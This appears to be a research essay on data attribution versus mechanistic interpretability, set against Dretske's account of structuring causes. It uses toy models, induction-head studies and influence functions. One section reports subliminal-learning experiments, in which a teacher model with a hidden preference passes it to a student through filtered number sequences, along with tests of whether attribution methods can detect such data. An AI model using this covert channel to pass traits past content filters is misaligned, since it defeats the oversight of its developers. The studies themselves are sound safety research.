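A very small model shows the difference exactly. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at zero. Its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the target 1.

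Because the two inputs are equal, every gradient step changes both weights by the same amount. Training ends when the weights add up to 1, so they become (½, ½). Given the new input (1, 0), the model outputs ½. Ablating the first input's contribution, w₁x₁, reduces the output to 0.

We then retrain from zero with two more examples, (1, 0) with the target 0 and (0, 1) with the target 1. Only the weights (0, 1) fit all three examples, so the output for (1, 0) is again 0.

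| Input | Original model | First contribution ablated | Model retrained with the extra examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | ½ | 1 |

On (1, 0), both interventions lower the output from ½ to 0, but they explain different things. Ablation shows that the whole ½ came through the first input. Retraining on data that separates the two inputs in this way gives the first input no weight, which shows that the original model gave it weight because its training data never separated them.

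The other rows matter for prediction and repair. Suppose 0 is the correct answer for (1, 0). Ablating the first contribution corrects that answer but also lowers the answer for (1, 1) from 1, which is correct, to ½. Retraining corrects the answer for (1, 0) and keeps the answer for (1, 1) correct.

Each result also depends on the alternative the researcher chose. In the original training data, x₁ was always 1, so the first contribution averaged ½ under the final weights. Replacing it with that average would leave the output for (1, 0) unchanged, so the first input would seem not to matter. If the extra examples had instead been (1, 0) with the target 1 and (0, 1) with the target 0, retraining would have raised the output to 1.

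Retraining without the original example leaves both weights at zero, so the output for (1, 0) is again 0. This supports the claim that training on (1, 1) was necessary for the output of ½, but it doesn't explain why the two weights are equal. The equality also depends on the starting weights. Training on the same example from (0.3, −0.3) ends at (0.8, 0.2), because each step still adds the same amount to both weights.

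### What each kind of attribution leaves open

Different training histories can produce the same circuit. Suppose someone trains a second two-weight model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with the target ½. Its weights are also (½, ½), so no ablation or other test on the finished weights can distinguish the two models. But their outputs for (0, 1) depend on different training examples. Without its (0, 1) example, the second model would end with the weights (½, 0) and output 0 for that input. The first model was never trained on (0, 1) and outputs ½ for it because of its (1, 1) example.

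Knowing the result of every possible retraining run wouldn't determine the circuit either. A different model could first compute s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, then learn one weight for each. This only rotates the inputs, and gradient descent from zero gives the same results in rotated coordinates, so this model produces the same outputs as the original design whatever the training data.

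All data attributions for the two models agree, but their activation-level attributions differ. After training on (1, 1) with the target 1, both models output 1 for that input. In the original design, ablating either contribution leaves an output of ½. In the other, s contributes the whole output, so ablating s leaves 0 and ablating d leaves 1.

It is often unclear whether a circuit is the only good description of how a real network's fixed weights produce a behavior. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 chooses between two names. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should rank "Mary" above "John". They searched for small sets of connections that could perform the task with all other connections set to zero, and penalized each new search for reusing connections found in earlier ones.

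Two of the resulting sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each solved the task with 100% accuracy but shared only 96 connections. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ways the model performs a task, and should not count as the mechanism.

The experiment is better evidence of what each set of connections can do alone than of what it does in the intact model, where other connections may produce the same output. Each set worked after the researchers had switched off about 96% of the connections. When they instead removed only the smaller set, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though 1,193 of the larger set's 1,289 connections remained. The missing 96 may have been essential, or connections outside the larger set may have interfered.

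### Tracing a component to its training data

Some researchers now combine the two approaches by attributing an internal component to training examples. Kowal and colleagues' Concept Influence does this for a direction in activation space. Goodfire also connects internal states to training data, using *probe based data attribution*, and checks the results by editing the data and retraining.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) applies the idea to single components, mainly attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. It focuses on induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

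They use the influence function formula with two changes. The measured behavior φ is a score for how well the head performs its task on test sequences, and the gradients and the curvature matrix cover only the head's own weights. A training example with high influence should strengthen the head.

#### Earlier or later, but the same head

Chen, Luo and Pan checked the scores by retraining four models from the Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million weights. They kept the original seeds and data order and intervened during the part of training when the heads appear. In some runs they blocked the gradients of the highest-scoring examples, at most 10% of the total, and in others they duplicated those examples. Blocking delayed or weakened the heads, and duplication made them appear sooner. The same changes to random examples had little effect.

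Models from both kinds of run eventually reached similar head scores. Chen, Luo and Pan describe the selected examples as necessary for the circuit's development, but the results support only the narrower claim that the examples were necessary for the head to reach a certain strength by a certain step. In another run, induction heads kept strengthening even though the researchers had blocked a random 95% of the examples in one stretch of training.

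The structuring explanation therefore depends on the contrast. A particular group of texts can explain why a model had a strong induction head at an early step, but repetition throughout the training data is the right explanation for why the finished model has one. The convergence also suggests that different histories lead to similar circuits in real language models, as they do in the model with two weights, although similar scores don't prove that the heads work identically.

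#### Testing repetition itself

The highest-scoring examples were full of repetition. They included XML, LaTeX, database entries and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". To test whether the structure mattered more than the content, Chen, Luo and Pan had a language model describe the patterns and write programs that generated new text that followed them.

Adding this synthetic text raised the head scores by 10% to 16% in the four models. Patterns from the smallest model's examples raised the largest model's score from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns from the largest model's own examples raised it only to 0.521. These results are good evidence that repetition is the target property, because the new texts kept the structure of the originals without copying their content.

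Under the same interventions, in-context learning, the models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text, weakened or improved along with the induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan treat this as direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, though they acknowledge that hidden confounders could remain. For example, repetitive text might also train other components that help with the same task.

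Activation-level evidence can help here because ablating a head, unlike retraining on changed data, leaves the other components' weights unchanged. Chen, Luo and Pan cite Crosbie and Shutova's finding that ablating induction heads makes models worse at learning from a few examples in a prompt, which supports the heads' role in that ability.

The method's scores also would not capture the effect of a text that helped an induction head only by improving earlier components it relies on, such as heads that identify the previous token. For models with 1 and 7 billion weights, the researchers only inspected the highest-scoring texts and did not retrain.

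### Dividing an output among examples, steps and weights

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, divide a single output among training examples, training steps and weights all at once:

final output = initial output + Σₖ Σₜ Σᵢ c(k, t, i) + effect of weight decay.

Here c(k, t, i) is the amount that example k added to the output at step t through weight i. Adding up these amounts for one example gives a data attribution, and adding them up for one layer gives a component attribution. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero during training, whatever the data.

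In the two-weight model, the output of ½ for the input (1, 0) came entirely from the training example (1, 1), through the first weight. For the input (1, 1), the same example contributed ½ through each weight.

ExPLAIND resembles TracIn, but TracIn approximates each training step's effect using the gradient at a single point. ExPLAIND averages the query's gradient along the line between the weights before and after the step, which makes the sum exact in theory. It also accounts for AdamW's running averages. With 100 points along each line, the sums reproduced every classification by three small networks, but with 10 points they reproduced only 75% of one network's answers.

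#### A network that generalizes late

Eichin and colleagues applied the method to a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from zero at 113. By about step 800, the network had nearly perfect accuracy on its training examples but close to zero on new ones. By step 1,939, it answered all the new ones correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

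The scores suggested that the middle layers learned a useful representation of the numbers, and that the input and output layers then adapted to it. To test this, Eichin and colleagues copied the trained attention layer and the next layer into a network whose other weights were random. When they trained this network, it generalized within 200 steps and skipped the memorization phase.

This causal evidence comes from a third kind of intervention, which changed the weights at the start of training and kept the data the same. The result shows that these layers were enough to speed up learning, but it doesn't show which examples had produced the layers' representation.

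#### Exact sums and causal effects

Like TracIn's scores, ExPLAIND's entries can differ greatly from the effect of leaving an example out, even when they add up exactly. Eichin and colleagues say the method is not designed for causal explanations. When they used its scores to predict the effects of changing the training data, it performed about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, and none of the methods did well. The scores were more useful for components. Keeping only the highest-scoring weights of an image classifier preserved its accuracy about as well as an established pruning method did and kept its outputs closer to the original's. One likely reason the scores worked better for components is that removing a weight from a finished network involves no further training that could compensate for the loss.

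They also studied EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, using 37 checkpoints. Most of the early improvement came through the multilayer perceptron layers, and the attention layers became more important after about step 60,000. Because they used one new batch with a similar mix of languages instead of the original training data, the result describes which parts of the model were learning and when, but not which documents caused the learning.

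### The mathematics they share

Zhang and colleagues argue that methods for attributing a model's outputs to training data and to its components have much in common, and that both resemble older methods for attributing outputs to parts of the input. Each can be described with a row of switches, v, that include or exclude training examples, components, or parts of the input. A function F(v) gives the model's output for each setting of the switches, and the same four techniques apply in all three cases.

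| Technique | Parts of the input | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove something and measure the change | Covering part of an image | Leave-one-out retraining | Ablation and activation patching |
| Average over all orders of adding | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | Integrated gradients | Influence functions and TracIn | Attribution patching |
| Use a linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels and TRAK | COAR |

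Attributing an output to model components runs into the same problems as attributing it to training data because the two share the same mathematics. COAR scores a model's components and predicts the effect of removing several by adding their scores, so it can fail when components are redundant, just as additive data scores fail for duplicated documents. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe earlier work on GPT-2 in which some attention heads did little until researchers ablated the main heads for a task, and then took over, in the same way that Suzy breaks the window if Billy doesn't. Ablating the main heads alone would therefore make them seem less important than they were.

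Zhang and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of attribution differ mainly in perspective, not technique. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but the functions F are very different. For components, F covers one run of a trained model, which is fast and usually gives the same result every time. For training examples, F includes the whole learning process, so removing one example can change how the model learns from all the others.

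## Objections to treating data attribution as a test of Dretske's account

A critic can accept all the retraining results and still deny that they support Dretske's account, which combines two claims. The history claim is that something in a system's learning history structured its behavior. The content claim is that the history had this effect because of what one of the system's internal states indicated or meant. Removing data and retraining tests the history claim directly. Whether it also tests the content claim depends on what content is, whether researchers can isolate it, and whether training gives a network's states any content.

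### Meaning, information and coincidence

Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, argue that the real structuring causes are not the facts about meaning that Dretske had in mind. They first argue that he would have to distinguish meanings very finely. Suppose a rat learns one week to press a lever when a light is on, and the next week to run to a corner when the same light is on. Most people would say that the rat's internal state in response to the light means the same thing in both weeks. But the first week's lessons don't explain the running, so the meaning that explains the running would have to differ from the one that explains the pressing. Cases like this suggest why Hofmann and Schulte find the required meanings so counterintuitive.

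They then argue that even such narrow meanings are the wrong candidates for explaining the recruitment, and that facts about information are better ones. In Dretske's theory, carrying information about the light is only part of what gives the light-state its meaning. The state must also have the function of indicating the light. It acquires that function through recruitment, so having the function can't have caused the recruitment. But the state already carried information about the light before the training began.

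Their last step replaces information with co-instantiation, which here means that the state and the light occurred together on particular occasions. A claim about information is general, since it concerns how probable the light is whenever the state occurs, but learning depends only on what actually happens in the box. If the state and the light had occurred together by chance during the training sessions, the rat would still have learned to press.

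In a neural network, a gradient step on the last layer uses only a unit's activation, the label and the network's current output for one picture. It does not depend on how reliably the unit detects pandas in general. Suppose a unit responds to bright pictures and, by chance, all 40 panda pictures in a small training set are bright while the rest are dark. The unit gains a strong link to "panda", although brightness is unrelated to pandas outside this dataset. Researchers could confirm this by retraining on a new sample from the same source, because the link would not form without the coincidence.

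A defender of Dretske can reply that luck doesn't explain the patterns in large datasets. Millions of plural subjects in a corpus take plural verbs because English speakers follow a rule. If the rule had been different, the corpus and the model would have been different too, so by Woodward's standard the rule is also a cause of the model's behavior. But the rule affects the model through the sentences in the corpus, and a model trained on the same sentences would behave the same way even if they had arisen by accident.

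Hofmann and Schulte's argument doesn't undermine the history claim, because co-occurrences in the training data are part of the model's history. But it does mean that retraining can't show that meaning, in Dretske's full sense, structured a behavior. Retraining can support the more modest content claim that C causes M because C occurred together with F in the training data.

### Properties that always occur together

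Even the modest claim requires naming a particular F, and learning often doesn't single one out. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, traces this problem to an ambiguity in Dretske's notion of indication. If indication requires perfect correlation, a state represents whatever it correlated with perfectly during learning, so it can be wrong only later, in a different environment. Buckner objects that real learners also make mistakes during training and rarely get perfectly reliable signals from their surroundings.

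If indication doesn't require perfect correlation, mistakes during training are no longer a problem, but the state indicates many things at once. In Buckner's example, the state that controls a bird's eating movements indicates "housefly", "fly", "prey" and "small, dark, moving speck", each to some degree. All of these correlate with the reward, and reward learning is sensitive only to such correlations.

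If two properties occur together in every training example, deleting examples can't separate them. Rewriting can, by creating examples that have only one of the properties, but it is less clear what we can infer from the result about the original model.

The model with two weights shows the difficulty precisely. Let the first input be 1 when a picture contains a panda and the second be 1 when it contains bamboo. The original training set has only pictures with both, all labeled "panda", and training with both weights starting at zero ends with the weights (½, ½). One researcher edits the pictures so that the label goes with the panda whether or not there is bamboo, while another edits them so that the label goes with the bamboo.

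| Training set | Final weights | Output for a panda alone | Output for bamboo alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, always both | (½, ½) | ½ | ½ |
| Label goes with the panda | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Label goes with the bamboo | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The model learns its label perfectly from either edited dataset. This shows that the learner can use either property, but not which one it used before. Testing the original model on pictures with only one of the two properties is a better way to find out, and it shows that the model used both equally.

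Even that answer depends on the starting weights as well as the data. With starting weights of (0.3, −0.3), the same training gives (0.8, 0.2), so the model relies on pandas four times as much as on bamboo, although nothing in the data distinguished the two. Saying that this model learned to recognize pandas because of the data would therefore overstate the data's role.

Rewriting is more informative when the network can learn from only one of the properties. If the network shrinks its pictures so much that bamboo becomes invisible, training on labels that go with bamboo alone would fail, which would rule out bamboo as the property the original model had used. Editing pronouns while leaving the rest of a document alone, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, can likewise establish that pronouns matter to a bias. But some properties can't be separated. A triangle with three equal sides always has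 three equal angles, so no training set could show whether a classifier learned to recognize equal sides or equal angles. Researchers might still find out from its activations if it computes lengths and angles differently.

Data experiments can eliminate some candidates for the property F, but they may not rule out all but one, and sometimes there may be no fact about which of the remaining candidates the training selected. The history claim doesn't have this problem, because training on pictures of pandas with bamboo produced the behavior whichever property mattered.

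### Traits that pass through unrelated numbers

Dretske's account assumes that the learning history is relevant to the behavior it produces. For example, the rat whose food depended on the light now responds to the light. In subliminal learning, however, a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection to that trait.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated part of their work on freely available models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. In both projects, the researchers tell a teacher model, for example, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues thousands of number sequences, and a filter discards anything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers. A student, which starts as a copy of the same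 model without the instruction, trains on the remaining sequences. A control student trains on numbers the model wrote without any such instruction. The researchers then ask both students for their favorite animal.

Students often name their teacher's favorite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of how the student of a cat-loving teacher can answer. In the reproduction, each student trained on 10,000 sequences. With Qwen2.5-7B and politicians instead of animals, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%.

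The effect is uneven. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on those animals' numbers, and a third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait. Training on these numbers also disrupted Qwen's answers more generally, so that only about half were valid, compared with 99% for the control.

A student and its control start from the same model and follow the same procedure with different data, so comparing them is a retraining counterfactual. The result strongly supports the history claim, because training on those numbers made the student name Trump. The content claim looks hopeless by comparison, because the numbers contain no mention of Trump and no example rewarded naming him.

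#### What the numbers carry

A defender of Dretske could reply that the numbers do carry information, though not the kind a reader would notice. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, collected the first number in each of 10,000 of the teacher's continuations and counted how often each appeared. They then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies, so no number depended on the ones before it. These sequences still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models, and 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models with about a billion weights. A preference for elephants can thus show up as slightly more frequent use of certain numbers.

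In the reproduction, a simple classifier could barely tell a teacher's sequences from the control's, scoring 0.53 where guessing gives 0.50. Even setting aside the difference in models, this doesn't contradict the frequency results, because a difference too small to identify one sequence can still add up over 10,000 of them.

The numbers' effect also depends on which model is trained on them. Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by shared initial weights. Under certain conditions, a gradient step toward the teacher's outputs also moves a student with the same initial weights toward the teacher in other respects. Tang and colleagues tested this explanation with Pythia models of 160 million weights, whose developers had varied the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data. The table gives the share of students that named the animal with a higher probability than any control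 did, and the median increase in that probability among those students, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require shared initial weights, but the effect is much smaller without them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* links the effect to LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a network's weights, so LoRA isn't necessary either, at least for Pythia.

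#### A side effect of learning

The student's history does contain something like recruitment, but for producing the teacher's numbers rather than for saying "owl". *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which training shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction that gives the teacher its trait. A likely explanation is that this shift makes the teacher's numbers more probable, so training on the numbers strengthens the shift. The same shift also makes the model say "owl" when someone asks about animals.

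If so, the model learned the shift because of its effect on numbers, and the preference for owls was a side effect. Similarly, if the nerve that makes a rat press a lever also made its tail twitch, rewarding the rat with food for pressing when a light is on would make its tail twitch whenever the light came on. The training would be a structuring cause of the twitching, even though the twitching never helped the rat get food.

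*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds evidence that students can acquire something broader than the teacher's preference. Students trained only on numbers learned to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. The average shift for 30 animal and color students grew from 0.81% with 10,000 number sequences to 5.44% with 100,000. The shift was similar whether the teacher loved the trait, merely thought about it or hated it. The teacher's attitude did affect students' text responses. Students named crimson as their favorite color 65% of the time when their teacher loved it and 3% of the time when their teacher hated it.

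Subliminal learning is a clear counterexample to the inference that if training examples caused a behavior, they did so because of what they were about. But it doesn't show that most behavior arises this way. The models in these experiments train on large amounts of narrow data from one source, usually a closely related model, whereas a general corpus contains ample direct evidence for patterns such as verb agreement.

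#### Whether attribution methods find the numbers

Attribution scores don't depend on what a text seems to be about, so researchers might use them to find responsible data that a human reader would miss. Weckbecker and colleagues tested this on three language models with three animals each. They scored every number sequence and every token within it, then trained new students on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked tenths. They compared these two students on a scale where 1 meant that they differed as much as a fully trained student differs from the original model.

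EK-FAC influence functions scored between 0.25 and 1.30 in all nine cases for individual tokens, but for whole sequences their scores were indistinguishable from zero in three cases. Simpler methods based on gradient similarity had no significant effect in more than a third of the tests. Results also varied within a single model. The top-ranked 30% of sequences were enough to produce the full preference in Qwen students of a dog-loving teacher, but the ranking worked much less well for elephants. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for such differences.

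Comparing teachers was a better way to find the responsible tokens. Teachers with different favorite animals write almost identical numbers if they always choose the most probable token, and the tokens at the few places where they differ transmit much of the preference. But someone investigating an unknown trait wouldn't have other teachers to compare. In this setting, then, actually retraining supports the history claim much more firmly than estimating the result does.

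### Gradient steps and functions about the world

One doubt about the content claim is that gradient steps may not recruit anything in Dretske's sense. In his example, the rat first presses the lever by accident and then gets food. A network that learns from text doesn't have to produce the right word first, because a gradient step raises the probability of the correct word even if the network would almost never have chosen it.

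The two kinds of learning are closer than they look. Suppose a network gives the correct word a probability of p, picks a word at random according to its probabilities, and gets a reward of 1 if the word is correct and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is p, so learning from reward follows the gradient of p. Ordinary training on text follows the gradient of log p, and the two are related by

∇p = p · ∇log p.

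For any one example, the average step therefore has the same direction in both cases and differs only in size. If p is 0.01, the average step in learning from reward is a hundredth as large, because the network finds the correct word only once in a hundred tries. The lucky first attempt affects how fast the network learns from an example, but not which connections the example strengthens. Nothing in a gradient step corresponds to the rat's hunger, which matters if the question is whether models have desires, but hunger doesn't make the rat's light-state, rather than some other state, a cause of pressing.

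#### Text and what it describes

It is harder to say whether training on text can give a state the function of indicating anything outside the text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, possibly through many intermediaries, and training must have selected the state because carrying this information helped. They argue that language models can meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote the text. A person's knowledge of ancient cities likewise depends on books.

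The condition about selection is harder to meet. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) argues that predicting the next word concerns only relations between words. A model could presumably learn to predict a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) makes a similar point with an example. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that answers "Warsaw" is now wrong about Poland but still right about which word is most likely to come next. Pretraining rewards only the probable word, so it would not tend to correct the mistake.

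Coelho Mollo and Millière reply mainly by appealing to fine-tuning, in which developers train chatbots further to give accurate answers. This training favors internal states that carry information about how things are. Williams agrees that when human raters judge the answers, a model can acquire the task of saying what is true, because the raters score false answers lower for being false.

Grindrod finds it odd that a comparatively small final stage of training should make the difference between having content and lacking it, given that GPT-3 was already impressive after pretraining alone. This part of his argument is weaker, because a short stage of training can select a particular internal state even if pretraining is what makes the model impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière also observe that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

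A fact can influence fine-tuning only through what the raters believe about it. If they all believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would reward that answer. But causes usually act through intermediaries. Food affects the rat's learning only through signals from its mouth and stomach, and few people would conclude that the rat learned nothing about food. A more useful test is whether training favors the truth when it differs from what people commonly say. Fine-tuning by well-informed raters passes this test, but pretraining doesn't.

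Williams proposes an experiment on the finished model. Researchers would adjust its activations to match either the real relations between countries and capitals or the statistics of how often the names occur together, and see which adjustment improves its answers more. This works only where the two differ, as they may with Australia and Sydney or Nigeria and Lagos. He notes that Chen, Gan and colleagues came close to this experiment when they pushed models' activations for city names away from the cities' true locations, which made the models worse at naming the right country. But the models had been trained only to predict text, so Williams thinks the researchers should have measured whether the answers became less probable. The researchers also didn't test the rival explanation based on word statistics.

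Retraining could supply the other half of the evidence by testing selection directly. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model with rewards for true answers and another with rewards for the most common answers, using only questions where the true answer is not the most common one. If an internal state that indicates a country's real capital gained control of the answer only in the copy rewarded for truth, its role would depend on truth and not just on word statistics. This would show that fine-tuning can select a state in this way, but not that it did so in any existing chatbot.

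Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that pretraining may sometimes be enough for a model to develop states that track something because tracking it helps prediction. In their example, a model trained to predict legal moves in a board game could develop states that track the position on the board. They also suggest that models might track features that match no human concept. Researchers who test only properties they can name would then miss these features.

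None of this undermines the verb agreement case, because a plural subject is part of the text. An activation pattern can indicate plural subjects, and training can link it to "are" because it indicates them, even if the model has no connection to actual keys or cabinets. The dispute limits the content claim to properties of text unless there is further evidence, but it doesn't affect the history claim.

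### Identical weights with different histories

A model's training history seems to explain nothing about its behavior that its weights don't already explain. Two networks with the same design and weights give the same probabilities for every prompt, even if one learned its weights from a corpus and the other's were copied from a file or set at random and happened to match. The two would also respond identically to ablation, patching, and further training with the same data and settings.

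Training history explains why a network has these weights and not others, even though it adds nothing to a prediction about a network whose weights are known. The same holds for any cause that acts through a lasting result. An engineer with the wiring diagram can predict when the garage door will open without knowing who installed the wires, but the installer's work still caused the wiring. Training history also helps predict how other networks would turn out, which can't be done from one network's weights alone.

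Training history can also guide the study of the network itself, since nobody can try every input. If all the training pictures of pandas contained bamboo, researchers have a reason to test the network on pictures of pandas without bamboo. The weights determine the result, but finding the right test from the weights alone could take much longer.

The case is a bigger problem for content. In Dretske's theory, a state represents something only if it acquired the function of doing so through learning. A state in the network that learned from a corpus could therefore represent plural subjects, while the identical state in the random network represents nothing. Both networks still answer "are", so content makes no difference to how the state produces the answer now. Dretske could accept this, because he used content to explain how the arrangement arose. But that defense again requires meaning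 to have structured the network, and Hofmann and Schulte's argument implies that co-occurrences did so instead.

On Buckner's theory, a state's content depends on future learning. The state represents whatever it tends to become better at indicating as the learner corrects its prediction errors. Two identical networks with the same future training would therefore have the same content, whatever their pasts, so removing past data and retraining would test how a state arose but not what it represents. However, the theory doesn't fit a released model very well, because the model's weights no longer change in response to errors once developers stop training it.

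The two-weight models that reached (½, ½) from different training examples also show a weakness of methods that use only the final weights. Both models fit their training examples exactly, so the gradient of the loss on each example is zero, and a damped influence function gives every example a score of zero. Yet the model trained only on (1, 1) outputs ½ for (1, 0) entirely because of that example, an effect that TracIn would detect.

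### From a list of examples to an explanation

Even if an attribution method scored every training example correctly, someone might reasonably feel that the scores don't explain why the model answered "are".

Part of the problem is that the question usually has an unstated contrast. Someone may want to know why the model wrote "are" and not "is", or why it wrote "are" and not "were". Sentences with plural subjects matter to the first contrast, and sentences in the present tense to the second. A score for the probability of "are" mixes the two. Researchers can fix this by measuring a difference instead, such as

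φ = log p("are") − log p("is").

A sentence that raises both probabilities by the same factor then has no effect on φ. This means we can use the scores to answer a definite question, but there may still be millions of scores.

A list of influential training examples isn't a useful explanation by itself, because it doesn't identify what the examples have in common. Someone building the next model could use an explanation such as "training on worked examples gave the model this skill." The list may not be worth generalizing from either, since the most influential blocks in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments changed from run to run.

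This objection is right about lists of training examples, but it applies less to experiments that start from a hypothesis, such as randomizing verbs in the training data to test whether a model learned subject-verb agreement from how verbs were paired with subjects. In these experiments, the hypothesis provides the explanation, and attribution scores at most help researchers choose which hypothesis to test.

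The training examples that an attribution method returns can't always suggest an explanation. For the student model that learned a preference for dogs from number sequences generated by its teacher, a perfect method would return a list of those sequences, and nobody could tell from reading them why the student has the preference. The explanation is that the teacher had the same preference, and this fact about the data's origin appears nowhere in the data.
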